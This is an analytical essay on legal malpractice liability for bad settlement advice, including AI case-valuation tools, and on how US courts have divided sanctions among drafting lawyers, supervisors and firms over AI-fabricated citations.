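The 0.75% is probably also too low because its denominator, 16,741, appears to be the raw result of a keyword search for words like "attorney" near words like "malpractice" or "violate". Such a search would also catch opinions that have nothing to do with malpractice, whereas Moffitt's team checked the 125 by hand. Settlement and negotiation made up a larger share of claims in two other studies, 5.8% in an ABA study of claims from 2012 to 2015 and just under 10% in a study of Missouri claims. About a fifth of the Missouri clients with such claims received some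 payment. Both figures include business negotiations, such as leases, and complaints that never became lawsuits. The true share is therefore uncertain, but it is small for a system in which roughly two-thirds of civil cases settle.

Part of the explanation may be that clients don't notice the bad advice. A client who settles for half of what the claim was worth still receives a cheque and may be fairly content, whereas a loss at trial is obvious. The client also made the final decision, and people are slow to conclude that they chose badly.

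### Rules designed for trials

Moffitt's main explanation is that courts developed malpractice law with trial lawyers in mind and then applied it to settlement. He identifies three assumptions that make sense at trial but protect lawyers from almost any complaint about a settlement.

Clients seldom recover partly because courts defer to a lawyer's strategic choices. Under *judgmental immunity*, a rule in many US states, a lawyer is not negligent for a reasonable professional judgment that turns out badly. The rule is meant to keep a second jury from deciding, for example, whether the lawyer should have called one witness before another. Lawyers Mutual of Kentucky's *Unsettling Settlements and Its Malpractice Down the Home Stretch* applies the same principle to settlement: lawyers do not guarantee results and are not liable for errors of judgment on uncertain, debatable points. The company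 insures lawyers, so it has an interest in reading the rule broadly, but courts have largely agreed with it. The protection is very wide because almost everything about the value of a disputed claim is uncertain and debatable.

Moffitt responds that advising a client differs from bargaining with an opponent. Whether an opening offer was wise depends on how the other side would have reacted, which is hard to reconstruct. Telling a client the odds at trial doesn't require guessing at an opponent's reactions, so he sees less reason to defer to the lawyer's judgment. This seems right, although predicting what a jury will do is also difficult.

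Another assumption is that a lawyer's mistake will lead to a worse result in court. Courts therefore use the *case-within-a-case* method, which requires the client to prove that the original case would have ended better without the error. This method can be a poor fit for claims about settlement advice. Andrew Ordon, a doctor, was told by his lawyer that settling a Connecticut disciplinary complaint for a $2,500 fine would have essentially no effect on his practice anywhere. California and New York then disciplined him because of the settlement. Ordon sued for malpractice, complaining that the lawyer had misdescribed the deal, but he lost because he could not prove that he would have won before the Connecticut board.

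The loss from a bad settlement also depends on other people's decisions, because the client agreed to the terms and the opponent would have had to agree to better ones. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court adopted the strictest rule in 1991, when it held in *Muhammad v. Strassburger* that a client who agreed to a settlement cannot sue the lawyer over it without showing fraud. A dissenting judge called the decision a "LAWYER'S HOLIDAY", and most states have refused to follow it.

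People settle partly for things that courts do not award, such as confidentiality, an apology or a continuing business relationship. The last assumption, that a client's loss is whatever a court could have awarded, leaves these out. A lawyer who mishandles one of them may do real harm that a court regards as too speculative to value.

### A $300,000 claim that settles for $150,000

Suppose a baker sues the maker of a faulty oven. He has a 45% chance of winning $800,000, and going to trial will cost him $60,000 whether he wins or loses. The claim is worth

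0.45 × $800,000 − $60,000 = $300,000.

His lawyer's valuation tool wrongly puts the chance at 25% and so values the claim at $140,000. The manufacturer offers $150,000. The baker accepts on the lawyer's advice and gives up a claim worth twice as much.

If he sues the lawyer, he must prove that he would more likely than not have won at trial. With a 45% chance he can't, so he recovers nothing. If the true chance had been 55%, he could have met that standard, and a court would treat the trial as won. He could then claim the $800,000, less the $60,000 in costs and the $150,000 he already has.

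| True chance of winning | Value of the claim | Value lost by settling at $150,000 | Case-within-a-case award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | $300,000 | $150,000 | $0 |
| 55% | $380,000 | $230,000 | $590,000 |

An increase from 45% to 55% adds $80,000 to the value of the baker's claim but $590,000 to his award, which is too low at 45% and far too high at 55%.

The $0 depends on everyone agreeing that the chance was 45%. In practice, a new jury usually hears the original evidence and decides who should have won. If 45 juries in 100 would have sided with the baker in the original case, perhaps 45 in 100 would do so in the new one, which would give him some chance of recovering $590,000. But he would also have to prove that the lawyer was negligent. If he had a 50% chance of proving that, and the two questions were independent, his overall chance would be about 23%. He would be paying to litigate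 two cases in one, and a malpractice lawyer working for a share of the winnings might well turn him down.

### Proving that a better settlement was available

The baker could prove a loss despite having only a 45% chance at trial. Suppose the manufacturer's insurer had authorised its lawyer to pay up to $280,000. If the baker can prove that the insurer would have paid this and that he would have accepted it, his loss is $130,000.

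The best evidence of what an opponent would have paid is in its insurer's files, and the insurer has little reason to help. A Maryland court remarked in *Thomas v. Bethea* (1998) that an opponent is unlikely to admit that it would have paid substantially more. Clients also have to be precise about what they would have done. In *Rogers v. Zanetti* (2017), a lawyer never told his client about an offer to end a lawsuit for $450,000 and control of a company. The client testified that he would have tried to settle, but not that he would have accepted that offer, and the Texas Supreme Court ruled against him.

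California has seemed even stricter. In *Filbin v. Fitzgerald* (2012), its Court of Appeal required clients who settle and then sue to prove their losses to a "legal certainty". Kaufman Dolowich (2017) explained that, taken literally, this would mean proving that the client would have won, how much the court would have awarded and that the defendant could have paid it. But in *Masellis v. Law Office of Leslie F. Jensen* (2020), another panel of the same court held that the phrase did not raise the ordinary standard of proof, under which clients need to show only that their claims are more likely true than not.

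Settlement data can sometimes supply the missing proof. After an explosion at its Texas City refinery in 2005, BP decided to settle every claim. One injured worker, Jose Elizondo, received $50,000 and later sued his lawyers for settling for too little. The Texas Supreme Court accepted in 2013 that an expert could compare his settlement with what BP had paid people in similar positions. Elizondo still lost, because his expert had not adequately explained how the comparison worked. Few defendants settle thousands of similar claims, so this kind of proof would rarely be available to a baker with one faulty oven. A large car insurer does, so the approach is more promising for someone like Roberts if she can get the data.

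### Loss of a chance in England

English courts can award damages for *loss of a chance*, a share of what the client might have won. In the leading case, *Allied Maples v. Simmons & Simmons* (1995), solicitors failed to warn a client buying a business about hidden lease liabilities. Nobody could know whether the seller would have agreed to better protection. The Court of Appeal held that the client must prove, as more likely than not, what it would have done with proper advice. The client need only show a real and substantial chance that someone else would have acted in its favour, and the court scales the damages to that chance. The UK Supreme Court confirmed this approach in *Perry v. Raleys* (2019).

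An English court would therefore ask first whether the baker would have refused $150,000 if he had known his true chance of winning. This is hard to prove because, at 45%, he was still more likely to lose than win, and losing would have left him $60,000 poorer. A cautious owner might have taken the money anyway. If the judge believes he would have refused, the trial he gave up was worth $300,000 and the award would be about $150,000. England's costs rules barely change the award. If each side spent $60,000 and the loser paid both bills in full, the trial would have been worth $294,000 and the award would be $144,000.

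The court could also award damages for the lost chance of a better settlement. If the judge thought there was a 60% chance that the insurer would have paid $280,000, and that otherwise the $150,000 offer would have stayed open, the baker would receive 60% of the $130,000 difference, or $78,000. In practice, the percentages judges use are often rough impressions.

Moffitt wants American courts to adopt a similar measure for settlement advice, one that compares what the client received with the value of the choice the client would have made with competent advice. For the baker, this also comes to $150,000. If his chance had been 55%, it would come to $230,000, much less than the $590,000 he could claim now. Some US states already allow patients to recover damages for a lost chance of survival or cure, but courts have generally not extended this to clients who sue their lawyers.

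He considers the objection that more liability would make legal services more expensive, but answers that the extra work is modest, because a competent lawyer has already formed a view of the claim and would mostly need to write it down. He replies to the worry that lawyers would stop recommending settlement by pointing out that advice to reject an offer can be just as negligent as advice to accept one. He takes more seriously the possibility that negligence suits are a poor way to deter bad advice, since lawyers are hard to sue and only large losses justify the expense. His proposal does not remove that problem and could make it worse for some clients, because a malpractice lawyer may be less interested in a $230,000 claim than in one for $590,000.

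### What a saved AI estimate would prove

Many of Moffitt's 125 cases began with a dispute over what the lawyer had said. In an older Florida case that he cites separately, a lawyer allegedly told a client she was 99% sure to win and would be "crazy" to accept a million dollars, but refused to put the 99% in writing. Moffitt suggests that written advice should become normal practice, and that courts might one day presume against a lawyer who has no record.

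A valuation tool may create that record automatically. The record could show the date, the documents the firm uploaded, the 25% estimate and the past cases it was based on. A client who sues a former lawyer generally gives up confidentiality over the advice in dispute, so both sides would probably see the record.

How much it helps the baker depends on why the estimate was wrong. If the firm forgot to upload an engineer's report that blamed the oven, the omission would appear in the upload log, and running the tool again with the report might raise the estimate to 45%. No one can rerun a lawyer's intuition this way. The vendor would need to have kept the old version of the model, though, since an updated one might give a different answer for unrelated reasons.

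If the firm uploaded everything and the model was bad at oven cases, the record may help the lawyer more, because it would show that the lawyer consulted a commercial product, received a low figure and gave advice consistent with it. Malpractice law compares lawyers with their peers, so this defence grows stronger as more of them use the same tools. If most local lawyers would have accepted the 25% figure, the baker will struggle to show that the lawyer was careless to accept it.

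The defence of judgmental immunity protects a lawyer's judgment, and a lawyer who merely repeats an AI tool's number has arguably not exercised any. The National Law Review advises that lawyers who choose an AI model must ask about its limitations, and train and supervise the people who use it accordingly. A lawyer who never asked how often the tool was wrong would struggle to argue that relying on it was reasonable. Vendors' own statements could also weaken the defence. EvenUp's *Leveraging AI & Human Review in Demand Letters* (2025) tells injury lawyers that relying solely on AI for demand letters can be "borderline malpractice" and lead to undervalued claims. EvenUp was promoting a service that includes human review, but a client's lawyer could still show the passage to a jury.

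The law also has no clear rule for how wrong an estimate must be to count as negligent. Moffitt thinks nobody would call a lawyer negligent for saying 10% when the truth was 15%, but a client would have good reason to complain if the truth was 90%. An error of 20 percentage points, like the one in the baker's case, is probably often defensible, because experienced lawyers given identical information about a case often make very different predictions. The defence could likely find a respected lawyer who would also have said 25%.

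So the baker needs his own evidence that 45% was the correct figure. Moffitt knew of no court that had used commercial case-valuation services for this purpose, but thought expert witnesses might draw on them. An expert who did so would have to explain where the number came from. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reports that an expert in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit faced scrutiny after using ChatGPT to help create his report. A purpose-built valuation model should be easier to defend in court than a chatbot, but only if its vendor will disclose its data and error rates.

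Clients' own AI records could be used against them. In *United States v. Heppner* (February 2026), a criminal case, a federal court in New York held that a defendant's AI queries and the answers were not privileged, as LIANS, an insurer of Canadian lawyers, explains. The defendant had entered strategy material from his lawyers into an AI platform. If the baker asked a chatbot about the $150,000 offer and read in its answer that his chances were close to even, his former lawyer could argue that he knew the odds and settled anyway.

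Chatbots may also make complaints more common. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, lawyers said that clients who use AI develop unrealistic expectations and second-guess their lawyers more often. A client who would once have been fairly content can now ask a chatbot, a week after signing, whether the settlement was too low, and the answer will sometimes be right. But neither that answer nor the firm's saved estimate shows that the baker would have won at trial or that the insurer would have paid more. AI records mostly make it easier to prove what the lawyer did, but clients tend to lose because they can't prove what would have happened with different advice.

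### When a lawyer ignores an accurate prediction

In a 2018 talk called *The Malpractice of Hunches*, Ed Walters, founder of the legal research company Fastcase, imagined a lawyer making the opposite mistake. A program that is right 100% of the time recommends settling a case, but the lawyer ignores it, goes to trial and loses. Walters asked whether the client could sue for malpractice.

In a response published in Above the Law, Carolyn Elefant, a lawyer who writes about small law firms, noted that judgmental immunity would traditionally protect a lawyer who relied on years of experience. But most lawyers would agree that failing to look up a precedent that destroys the client's case is malpractice, and she could see why failing to consider a reliable prediction might be treated the same way. The comparison is imperfect because courts must follow a binding precedent but not a prediction,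 which only summarises what they have tended to do.

The conclusion also depends heavily on the 100% figure. In a well-known test published in 2004, Ruger and colleagues compared a statistical model with legal experts at predicting US Supreme Court decisions. The model correctly predicted 75% of the outcomes and the experts 59%. The model did much better, but it was wrong often enough that a lawyer could still reasonably disagree with it. The test also covered only which side would win on appeal, and such predictions are easier to score than estimates of an injury claim's settlement value.

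With a realistic tool, losing at trial does little to show whether the tool or the lawyer was right. Suppose the baker's tool correctly estimates a 25% chance of winning, but his lawyer has a hunch that it is nearer 45% and advises him to refuse the $150,000. He then loses at trial. He would lose 75% of the time if the tool was right and 55% of the time if the lawyer was right, so one loss is only weak evidence against the hunch.

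The baker would have a stronger complaint if his lawyer never mentioned the prediction. The decision to settle belongs to the client, and most clients would want to know about a 25% estimate from a good tool before refusing an offer. If the lawyer tells the baker about the estimate, gives sensible reasons for doubting it and lets him choose, the lawyer has probably done little wrong. It is less clear whether a professional could be negligent for not consulting such a tool at all, a question the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce took up for English law in 2026.

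If the baker can prove negligence, he is in a much better position here than when he settled for too little, because there was a definite offer and he can say he would have accepted it. Under the usual approach, he could claim the lost $150,000 and perhaps the $60,000 he spent on the trial. But the offer was worth only $10,000 more than the claim's true value of $140,000. He could therefore recover $210,000 for a mistake that cost him $10,000 in expected value, but nothing for the earlier mistake, which cost him $150,000. A lawyer who cared only about avoiding liability would have good reason to go along with a low estimate and recommend settlement.

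Elefant worried that fear of malpractice claims could deter the solo and small-firm lawyers who often take cases that look hopeless. Her examples of such cases include *District of Columbia v. Heller*, in which the Supreme Court struck down Washington's handgun ban in 2008, and homeowners' novel defences against foreclosure. She argued that software trained on past cases would have advised against many of them. Her concern is a good reason not to treat disagreement with a prediction as negligence in itself, but a weaker reason to keep the prediction from the client, who may be happy to fight a case with a 10% chance of success to change the law.

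### AI-related malpractice claims so far

As of early December 2026, no malpractice suit over AI-based settlement advice appears to have been reported in the news. Reporters would miss a complaint that nobody noticed on a court's docket, or a claim that an insurer paid before the client sued. Because clients seldom sue over any settlement advice, the lack of reported suits is weak evidence about how often the tools mislead people.

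In a 2026 survey by the insurance broker EPIC, seven of 13 insurers of lawyers reported an increase in AI-related claims over the past year, according to Snape's *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*. The 13 cover more than 80% of the 200 largest US firms by revenue, according to Bolivar's *AI claims reach legal malpractice market*. The survey figure does not separate claims over invented citations from those over leaked client information or poor valuations. EPIC also found that 11 of the 13 were spending materially more on defending malpractice claims, which gives them a reason to settle early and out of public view.

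The closest lawsuit in subject matter is an insurer's suit against OpenAI, not a malpractice case. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* reports that a woman who had already settled with the insurer, Nippon, turned to ChatGPT after a lawyer declined to reopen her case, and that Nippon later sued OpenAI. ChatGPT had not advised her on whether to settle.

In another dispute, Reaves Law Firm of Memphis did sue its former lawyers at Baker Donelson for malpractice, blaming them for the loss of an employment case that ended in a judgment of more than $3.6 million against it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Memphis Law Firm Sanctioned Over Repeated Misuse of GenAI Tools* (2026), the AI problem was in Reaves's own court papers, which contained made-up quotations, and the judge ordered Reaves to pay Baker Donelson for the misuse.

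## How US courts divide sanctions among drafting lawyer, supervising partner and firm

US judges have punished lawyers over AI-written court papers far more often than clients have sued over settlement advice. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counts 367 federal cases in 2025 that involved AI-induced fabrications, misquotations and similar errors, and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026. The most useful rulings for dividing responsibility involve one lawyer who drafted a paper, another who signed it or supervised the work, and a firm that employed them. These rulings all concern court filings rather than advice about whether to settle.

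### Cassata v. Michael Macrina Architect

Michele and Ross Cassata were enlarging a beach house on Long Island when, they allege, its entire wooden frame collapsed in January 2023. They sued the architecture firm, which raised 36 defences. The Cassatas then asked the court to strike all 36, or at least 32 of them. Maria-Eleni Kiousenterlis, an associate at the architecture firm's law firm, Milber Makris Plousadis & Seiden, wrote the brief opposing this request. She had joined the bar fourteen months earlier.

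Kevins (2026), in *Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C.*, gives an unusually full account of what each person did. A lawyer's brief cited two nonexistent cases, attributed an invented quotation to one of them, and relied on two real cases for points they do not support. She had copied much of the text from another lawyer's brief in an unrelated dispute, where a judge had already criticised the nonexistent cases in it. The Cassatas' lawyers noticed the problems, and the trial judge called a hearing.

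Kiousenterlis admitted the errors but denied using AI. She said she had found the other brief on Westlaw, a legal research service, and copied from it without checking. Kevins thought it more likely that an AI tool had given Kiousenterlis a persuasive argument that she did not verify. Kevins pointed out that the law firm had recently acquired an AI version of Westlaw and that the brief barely fitted the case. This reasoning is fairly weak, since copying an old brief would explain both the invented cases and the poor fit. But it did not affect the result, because Kevins held that filing unverified authorities is sanctionable wherever they come from. The Cassatas therefore did not have to prove which tool, if any, had produced them.

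Thomas Fleming, the supervising partner, said that nothing at his level of review had suggested copying or misuse of AI. His review missed two fictitious cases that a database search would have exposed. He added that if Kiousenterlis had used AI, she had violated the firm's employee handbook, and that the firm had since retrained its staff on those provisions.

Two things undermined this defence. Fleming told Kevins that he did not "really know how to use any AI stuff", and Kevins did not see how he could supervise an associate's use of a tool he could not use himself. The handbook also covered only the use of AI. If Kiousenterlis was telling the truth, she had copied a brief containing AI inventions without using AI herself, and Fleming conceded that this might be a gap in the policy.

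The firm's first response made matters worse. Kiousenterlis wrote to the court apologising for "citation inaccuracies" and asking it to let a colleague redo the papers. The letter did not say where the text had come from or that any cases were fictitious. Fleming and another senior lawyer had revised it before Kiousenterlis sent it. She left the firm the next day.

Kevins found these breaches of New York's professional conduct rules:

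| Duty | Kiousenterlis | Fleming | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence, including keeping up with technology | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Diligence | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Not making frivolous arguments | Breach | Breach, for the copied text only | Breach |
| Candour to the court | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Supervision | Not at issue | Breach | Breach |
| Honesty | No breach, because she did not intend to deceive | No finding | No finding |

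New York's supervision rule is stricter than the ABA model. It binds the firm as well as its partners, and it makes supervisors responsible for misconduct they should have known about in time to act. Kevins relied on Fleming's inability to oversee the AI tool and on his role in the evasive letter.

Kevins struck the brief from the record. She ordered Kiousenterlis and Fleming to pay $1,000 each to a state fund that reimburses clients whose lawyers have stolen from them. She ordered the firm to pay $8,000 towards the Cassatas' legal fees and to give its own client a copy of the decision. She did not refer anyone for professional discipline. She considered Kiousenterlis's inexperience but did not excuse her because of it.

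The new associate and her supervisor therefore paid the same fine, and the firm paid four-fifths of the total. This approach is close to the opposite of responsibility dilution, because Kevins did not treat Fleming's failure to supervise as reducing Kiousenterlis's responsibility for checking her citations, or her failure to check them as excusing Fleming.

### Hill v. Workday

Courts can easily sanction a supervising partner who signs a bad brief, because the signature certifies that the signer made a reasonable inquiry. In *Hill v. Workday* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California went further and fined a managing partner who had neither written nor signed the brief.

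Lenden Webb owns a small firm that was representing Anthony Hill, a former in-house lawyer suing the software company Workday for discrimination. In July 2025 Katherine Cervantes, a lawyer Webb had trained and worked with for seven years, signed and filed a letter brief in a dispute over what evidence the parties had to exchange in discovery. It cited one case that does not exist and misdescribed another. Webb's name was in the signature block. He later admitted that he had not read the brief, checked it or supervised Cervantes's use of CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool.

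When Magistrate Judge Peter Kang asked for an explanation, Cervantes answered the same day and attended the hearing alone. Kang sanctioned her in an earlier *Hill v. Workday* order (2025) and told Webb, the firm's owner, to respond separately. Webb eventually explained that he had not thought the first order was directed at him, because he had done none of the research or drafting. Kang accepted this as an honest misunderstanding. It is also a clear example of responsibility dilution, since Webb thought he was not answerable for work he had not done himself.

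Kang could not use Rule 11, which does not apply to discovery motions. California's supervision rule was another obstacle because, like the ABA model, it does not hold supervisors responsible for a colleague's breach that they knew nothing about. Kang relied instead on the court's own rules, which incorporate California's standards of conduct, and on its *inherent power*, judges' authority to discipline lawyers who appear before them. He also treated the lack of supervision as Webb's own breach. Under a comment to the California rule, a supervisor can fail to make reasonable efforts without knowing that anything has gone wrong, so on this reasoning Webb's ignorance was not a defence.

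To decide how serious the failure was, Kang drew on *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research*, an October 2025 decision from Oklahoma that Kevins had also applied. The judge in *Mattox* asked three questions:

1. Did a person check every authority against a recognised legal source before filing?
2. Did the lawyers promptly disclose their use of AI and correct the record?
3. Did supervisors exercise real oversight, and did the firm have safeguards?

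The last question is about what the *Mattox* judge called the "institutional culture" that let unverified authorities reach the court. A firm's lack of an AI policy counts against it.

In Webb's case this meant comparing what the firm did before and after the error. Webb said the firm had given training on AI misuse before it adopted CoCounsel, although he had accepted a salesperson's assurance about the product. After the error, the firm bought software that checks citations, required staff to read every case they cite, held weekly training sessions and sent ten people to a legal technology conference in Boston. Kang credited Webb for this but noted with "lingering concern" that he had not described any new procedure for personally checking the citations in briefs filed under his name.

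This was sensible to notice, but the inquiry into the firm's culture was fairly shallow because it rested mainly on what Webb told the court after he was in trouble. Nobody audited the firm's other briefs or interviewed its staff, as the regulators did at Allstate.

Kang ordered Webb to pay $1,001 personally and barred the firm from paying it for him. California lawyers must report most court sanctions of $1,000 or more to the State Bar, which probably explains the odd figure. Webb also had to complete four hours of training, half of it on supervision, and circulate the order and training materials within the firm. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) says the case "appears to be rare" because the sanction was primarily for failing to oversee somebody else.

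### Eight other decisions

The table below compares eight more decisions. The figures for *Wadsworth*, *Johnson* and *Mattox* come from a chart of other rulings that Kevins attached to her opinion. The firm's payment in the Gordon Rees bankruptcy case comes from an extract of the ruling on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). ABA Journal's *Lawyer, law firm sanctioned for citing fake case in lead poisoning lawsuit* covers the Chicago case, and Mealey's *AI-Fake Cites Net New York Attorney, Firm $10,500 In Sanctions* (2026) covers the New York appeal. The two Delaware results come from Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* and Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*. *Local counsel* are locally licensed lawyers who work on a case with lawyers from elsewhere.

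| Case | Date | Drafter or AI user | Supervisor or co-signer | Firm | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (Wyoming, federal) | Feb 2025 | $3,000 and removal from the case | $1,000 each for supervisor and local counsel | No sanction | Neither co-signer checked the cases; firm paid Walmart's fees |
| *Johnson v. Dunn* (Alabama, federal) | July 2025 | Reprimand, disqualification, referral to the bar | Same for two colleagues; two others released | No sanction | Extreme carelessness by the lawyers despite the firm's warnings |
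| *Mattox* (Oklahoma, federal) | Oct 2025 | $3,000 | Fines of $1,000 and $2,000 | $23,423.90 in fees, split between two firms | No oversight and no adequate AI policy |
| Gordon Rees (Alabama, bankruptcy) | Nov 2025 | Reprimand | None reported | No sanction | Firm had already paid over $55,000 and tightened its checks |
| *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* (Illinois) | Dec 2025 | No sanction, but lost her job | $10,000 for the signer | $49,500 | Signer and firm let false citations through |
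| Trip-and-fall appeal (New York) | June 2026 | $8,000 | None reported | $2,500 | Fake citations and a late admission |
| Patent or commercial brief (Delaware, federal) | Nov 2026 | $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers | Local counsel in breach but not fined | None reported | Local counsel received the brief late and took responsibility |
| *Leiske v. Kidd* (Delaware Chancery) | Nov 2026 | $2,500 for the partner who used AI and signed | No sanction reported for those who checked citations | No sanction | The partner failed to verify the brief |

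The description of the Delaware federal brief as patent or commercial is a guess, since Law360's summary does not identify the dispute.

The totals follow no obvious scale. *Cassata* and the June appeal, both in New York and five months apart, brought sanctions of $10,000 and $10,500, but the individual lawyers paid 20% of the first sum and 76% of the second. *Bad AI Citation Sanction Slashed Amid 7th Circ. Guidance* (Konnath, 2026) reports that in May 2026 an Indiana federal judge rejected a recommended $7,500 sanction over a discovery brief, citing recent Seventh Circuit guidance. Oregon's Court of Appeals has tried to make fines more predictable with a formula for fake citations and quotations, which a federal court in Oregon used to reach a $15,500 fine in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026).

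The kind of penalty follows more of a pattern. Firms have mostly paid the other side's legal fees, while individuals have received the fines, reprimands and referrals. This was the division in *Cassata* and *Mattox*, and in practice in *Wadsworth* and the Gordon Rees case, where the firms paid before anyone ordered them to. It makes some sense, because a firm can afford the fees and a reprimand means more to a person with a licence. One exception is *Couvrette*, in which the lead lawyer had to pay more than $80,000 of the opponents' fees and local counsel more than $14,000, according to the UIC Law Library.

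### What moves a sanction up or down the chain

The signature on a filing matters most when courts decide whom to sanction. In the Chicago case, Danielle Malaty reportedly admitted using ChatGPT and not checking its output, but the judge fined the lawyer who signed the motion. In *Wadsworth*, the lawyer Rudwin Ayala asked his firm's own AI platform to add Wyoming case law to a motion, and eight of the nine cases cited did not exist. Thomson's *The Partner Who Signed the Brief* recounts that Ayala's supervisor may never have seen the motion before it was filed. The judge still fined the supervisor, because a lawyer who signs a paper has a *non-delegable duty* to check it and stays liable even when someone or something else does the checking.

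A lawyer's signature determines whether they are in breach, but the penalty also depends on their role. In February 2026 the US District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers who had signed papers for Lexos, which was suing the retailer Overstock, had breached Rule 11. The court fined local counsel $1,000. It only admonished the most junior lawyer, Michael Doell, because his supervisors had neither expected nor told him to check the substance, according to South Carolina Lawyers Weekly. Doell comes closest of anyone in these cases to Elish's moral crumple zone, though he could have looked up the citations.

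Courts do not always sanction the lawyers named on a filing. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), in the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, the signature block of one of the motions listed four Butler Snow lawyers, but only three were sanctioned. According to Kevins's chart, the judge released lawyers who had neither drafted the papers nor supervised the work. In a Louisiana case that Perez describes in *Louisiana Atty Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Filing* (2026), the lawyer who used AI paid $1,000 and three co-counsel paid nothing.

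Not knowing about false citations has helped supervisors much less. No judge found that Fleming, Webb or the supervisor in *Wadsworth* knew about them, but all three paid. William Lunsford, who led the practice group in *Johnson*, apologised, but it did not help him to explain how little he personally did to check his team's motions. Excusing supervisors because they had read nothing would reward the least careful ones.

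Courts can reduce a penalty when a lawyer is candid and find a new breach when the lawyer is not. In *Cassata*, the evasive letter that Fleming helped to revise counted against him under both the candour rule and the supervision rule. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, the signing lawyer, Richard Rollo, filed a "corrected" brief one day after his opponents complained. He had removed the quotation marks around invented statements of law but left the statements in. Will (2026) thought this had compounded the problem. In a case before the District of Columbia's appeals court, the drafter promptly admitted that four authorities did not exist and that she had never verified them. ComplexDiscovery reports that the firm's separate response "drew the sharpest language".

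Repayment has helped firms a great deal, although a firm that avoids a sanction may still pay more than one that is sanctioned. Gordon Rees voluntarily paid over $55,000 and received no sanction, whereas Goldberg Segalla, the firm in the Chicago case, was sanctioned $49,500. The practical difference is mostly in reputation and what each firm must tell other courts and insurers.

Lawyers can also face consequences at work that court sanctions don't reflect. Goldberg Segalla fired Malaty in June 2025, months before the judge decided that she would pay nothing. A court may therefore hold the lawyer who signed responsible after the firm has already blamed the one who drafted, and the firm's decision probably matters more to the person who lost a job.

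### Whether an AI policy protects the firm

Butler Snow had a written policy from June 2023 that required approval for AI use and independent verification of the results, according to the case tracker Legal AI Governance. Its lawyers in *Johnson* ignored the policy, but the court did not sanction the firm. Milber Makris also had written rules and blamed its associate for breaking them, but it paid $8,000. A policy is therefore not enough by itself to protect a firm from sanctions. Three differences between the cases help explain the different outcomes.

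Butler Snow's policy addressed the actual failure, which was using AI without checking the output. The Milber Makris handbook did not cover copying from other people's briefs. If both firms had required lawyers to open and read every cited case, the lawyers would have caught the error without needing to know whether AI was involved.

Someone also has to be able to enforce the policy. Fleming could not, because he did not understand the tool. Supreme Today's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11 Sanctions for Generative AI Misuse* reports that in the Lexos case, three lawyers at one firm cited its ban on AI in court filings and said they had not known that a lawyer working with them had used ChatGPT. They were still in breach, and a ban does little to protect a lawyer who signs another person's work without reading it.

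The third difference is the legal standard. In *Johnson* and the Gordon Rees case, the judges considered sanctioning the firms under the court's inherent power, which generally requires bad faith or something close to it. A firm that has warned and trained its lawyers is unlikely to have acted in bad faith. New York's supervision rule requires firms to make reasonable efforts, so a firm can breach it despite good intentions. Rule 11 is stricter still on paper, because it makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations "absent exceptional circumstances". This is close to *vicarious liability*, in which one legal person, such as an employer, is liable for another's wrong.

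*Leiske* shows how much discretion that exception gives judges. Delaware's Court of Chancery has the same rule, and Will ordered Richards, Layton & Finger to explain its AI policies, how it had communicated them to Rollo, its safeguards, and why it should not share responsibility. Rollo himself chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. He was leading a pilot of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use, and had left the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. Will fined Rollo but did not penalise the firm. That was generous to the firm, since the partner who failed to verify the brief was also one of the people responsible for its approach to AI.

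A firm's policy can also increase the penalty for individual lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025) reported that the judge in *Johnson* cited Butler Snow's repeated warnings as a reason why the lawyers deserved more than a fine and reprimand. The policy therefore helped the firm but counted against its lawyers. That seems fair when a partner ignores a clear instruction he could easily have followed. It would be less fair if a firm bought an AI tool, gave associates too little time to check its output, and then produced a handbook when something went wrong. As Wagner argued about Colossus, a written rule matters less than what the organisation makes it practical to do.

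It is hard to separate the effect of a firm's policies from the effect of its other conduct. Firms with good policies may also be the ones that confess quickly and can afford to repay the other side. The judge in the Gordon Rees case mentioned the firm's payment, its investigation of the lawyer's other filings, a new citation-checking policy and extra training together. Buchalter, a law firm that had filed hallucinated cases in an Oregon federal court, also avoided sanctions after one of its lawyers took the blame and the firm promised more training, according to ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame*. A firm that wants to avoid a sanction should probably do all of these things, but it is unclear from the cases which matters most.

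### Who receives the money

Very little sanction money reaches the client whose lawyer made the mistake. Fines usually go to the court or a public fund, and fee awards go to the other side, which may receive nothing if it missed the problem. ABA Journal reported that the California appeals court in *Noland v. Land of the Free* imposed a $10,000 sanction but refused to award fees to opponents who had not spotted the fabrications themselves.

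The sanction may even leave the client worse off. When Kevins struck the brief in *Cassata*, the architecture firm lost its written opposition to a motion that could remove all its defences. The firm had done nothing wrong in the litigation, and it received only a copy of the decision. National Law Review's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation* (2026) reports that a New York federal judge imposed case-ending sanctions in February 2026 over a lawyer's repeated false citations. Such sanctions penalise the client as well as the lawyer. The dismissal in *Couvrette* was easier to justify because the evidence suggested the client had taken part.

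Kevins's chart lists 34 other cases involving lawyers but records a refund to the client in only one, *Garner v. Kadince* in Utah. To recover money, clients in the other cases would have to sue for malpractice and prove that an honest brief would have won.

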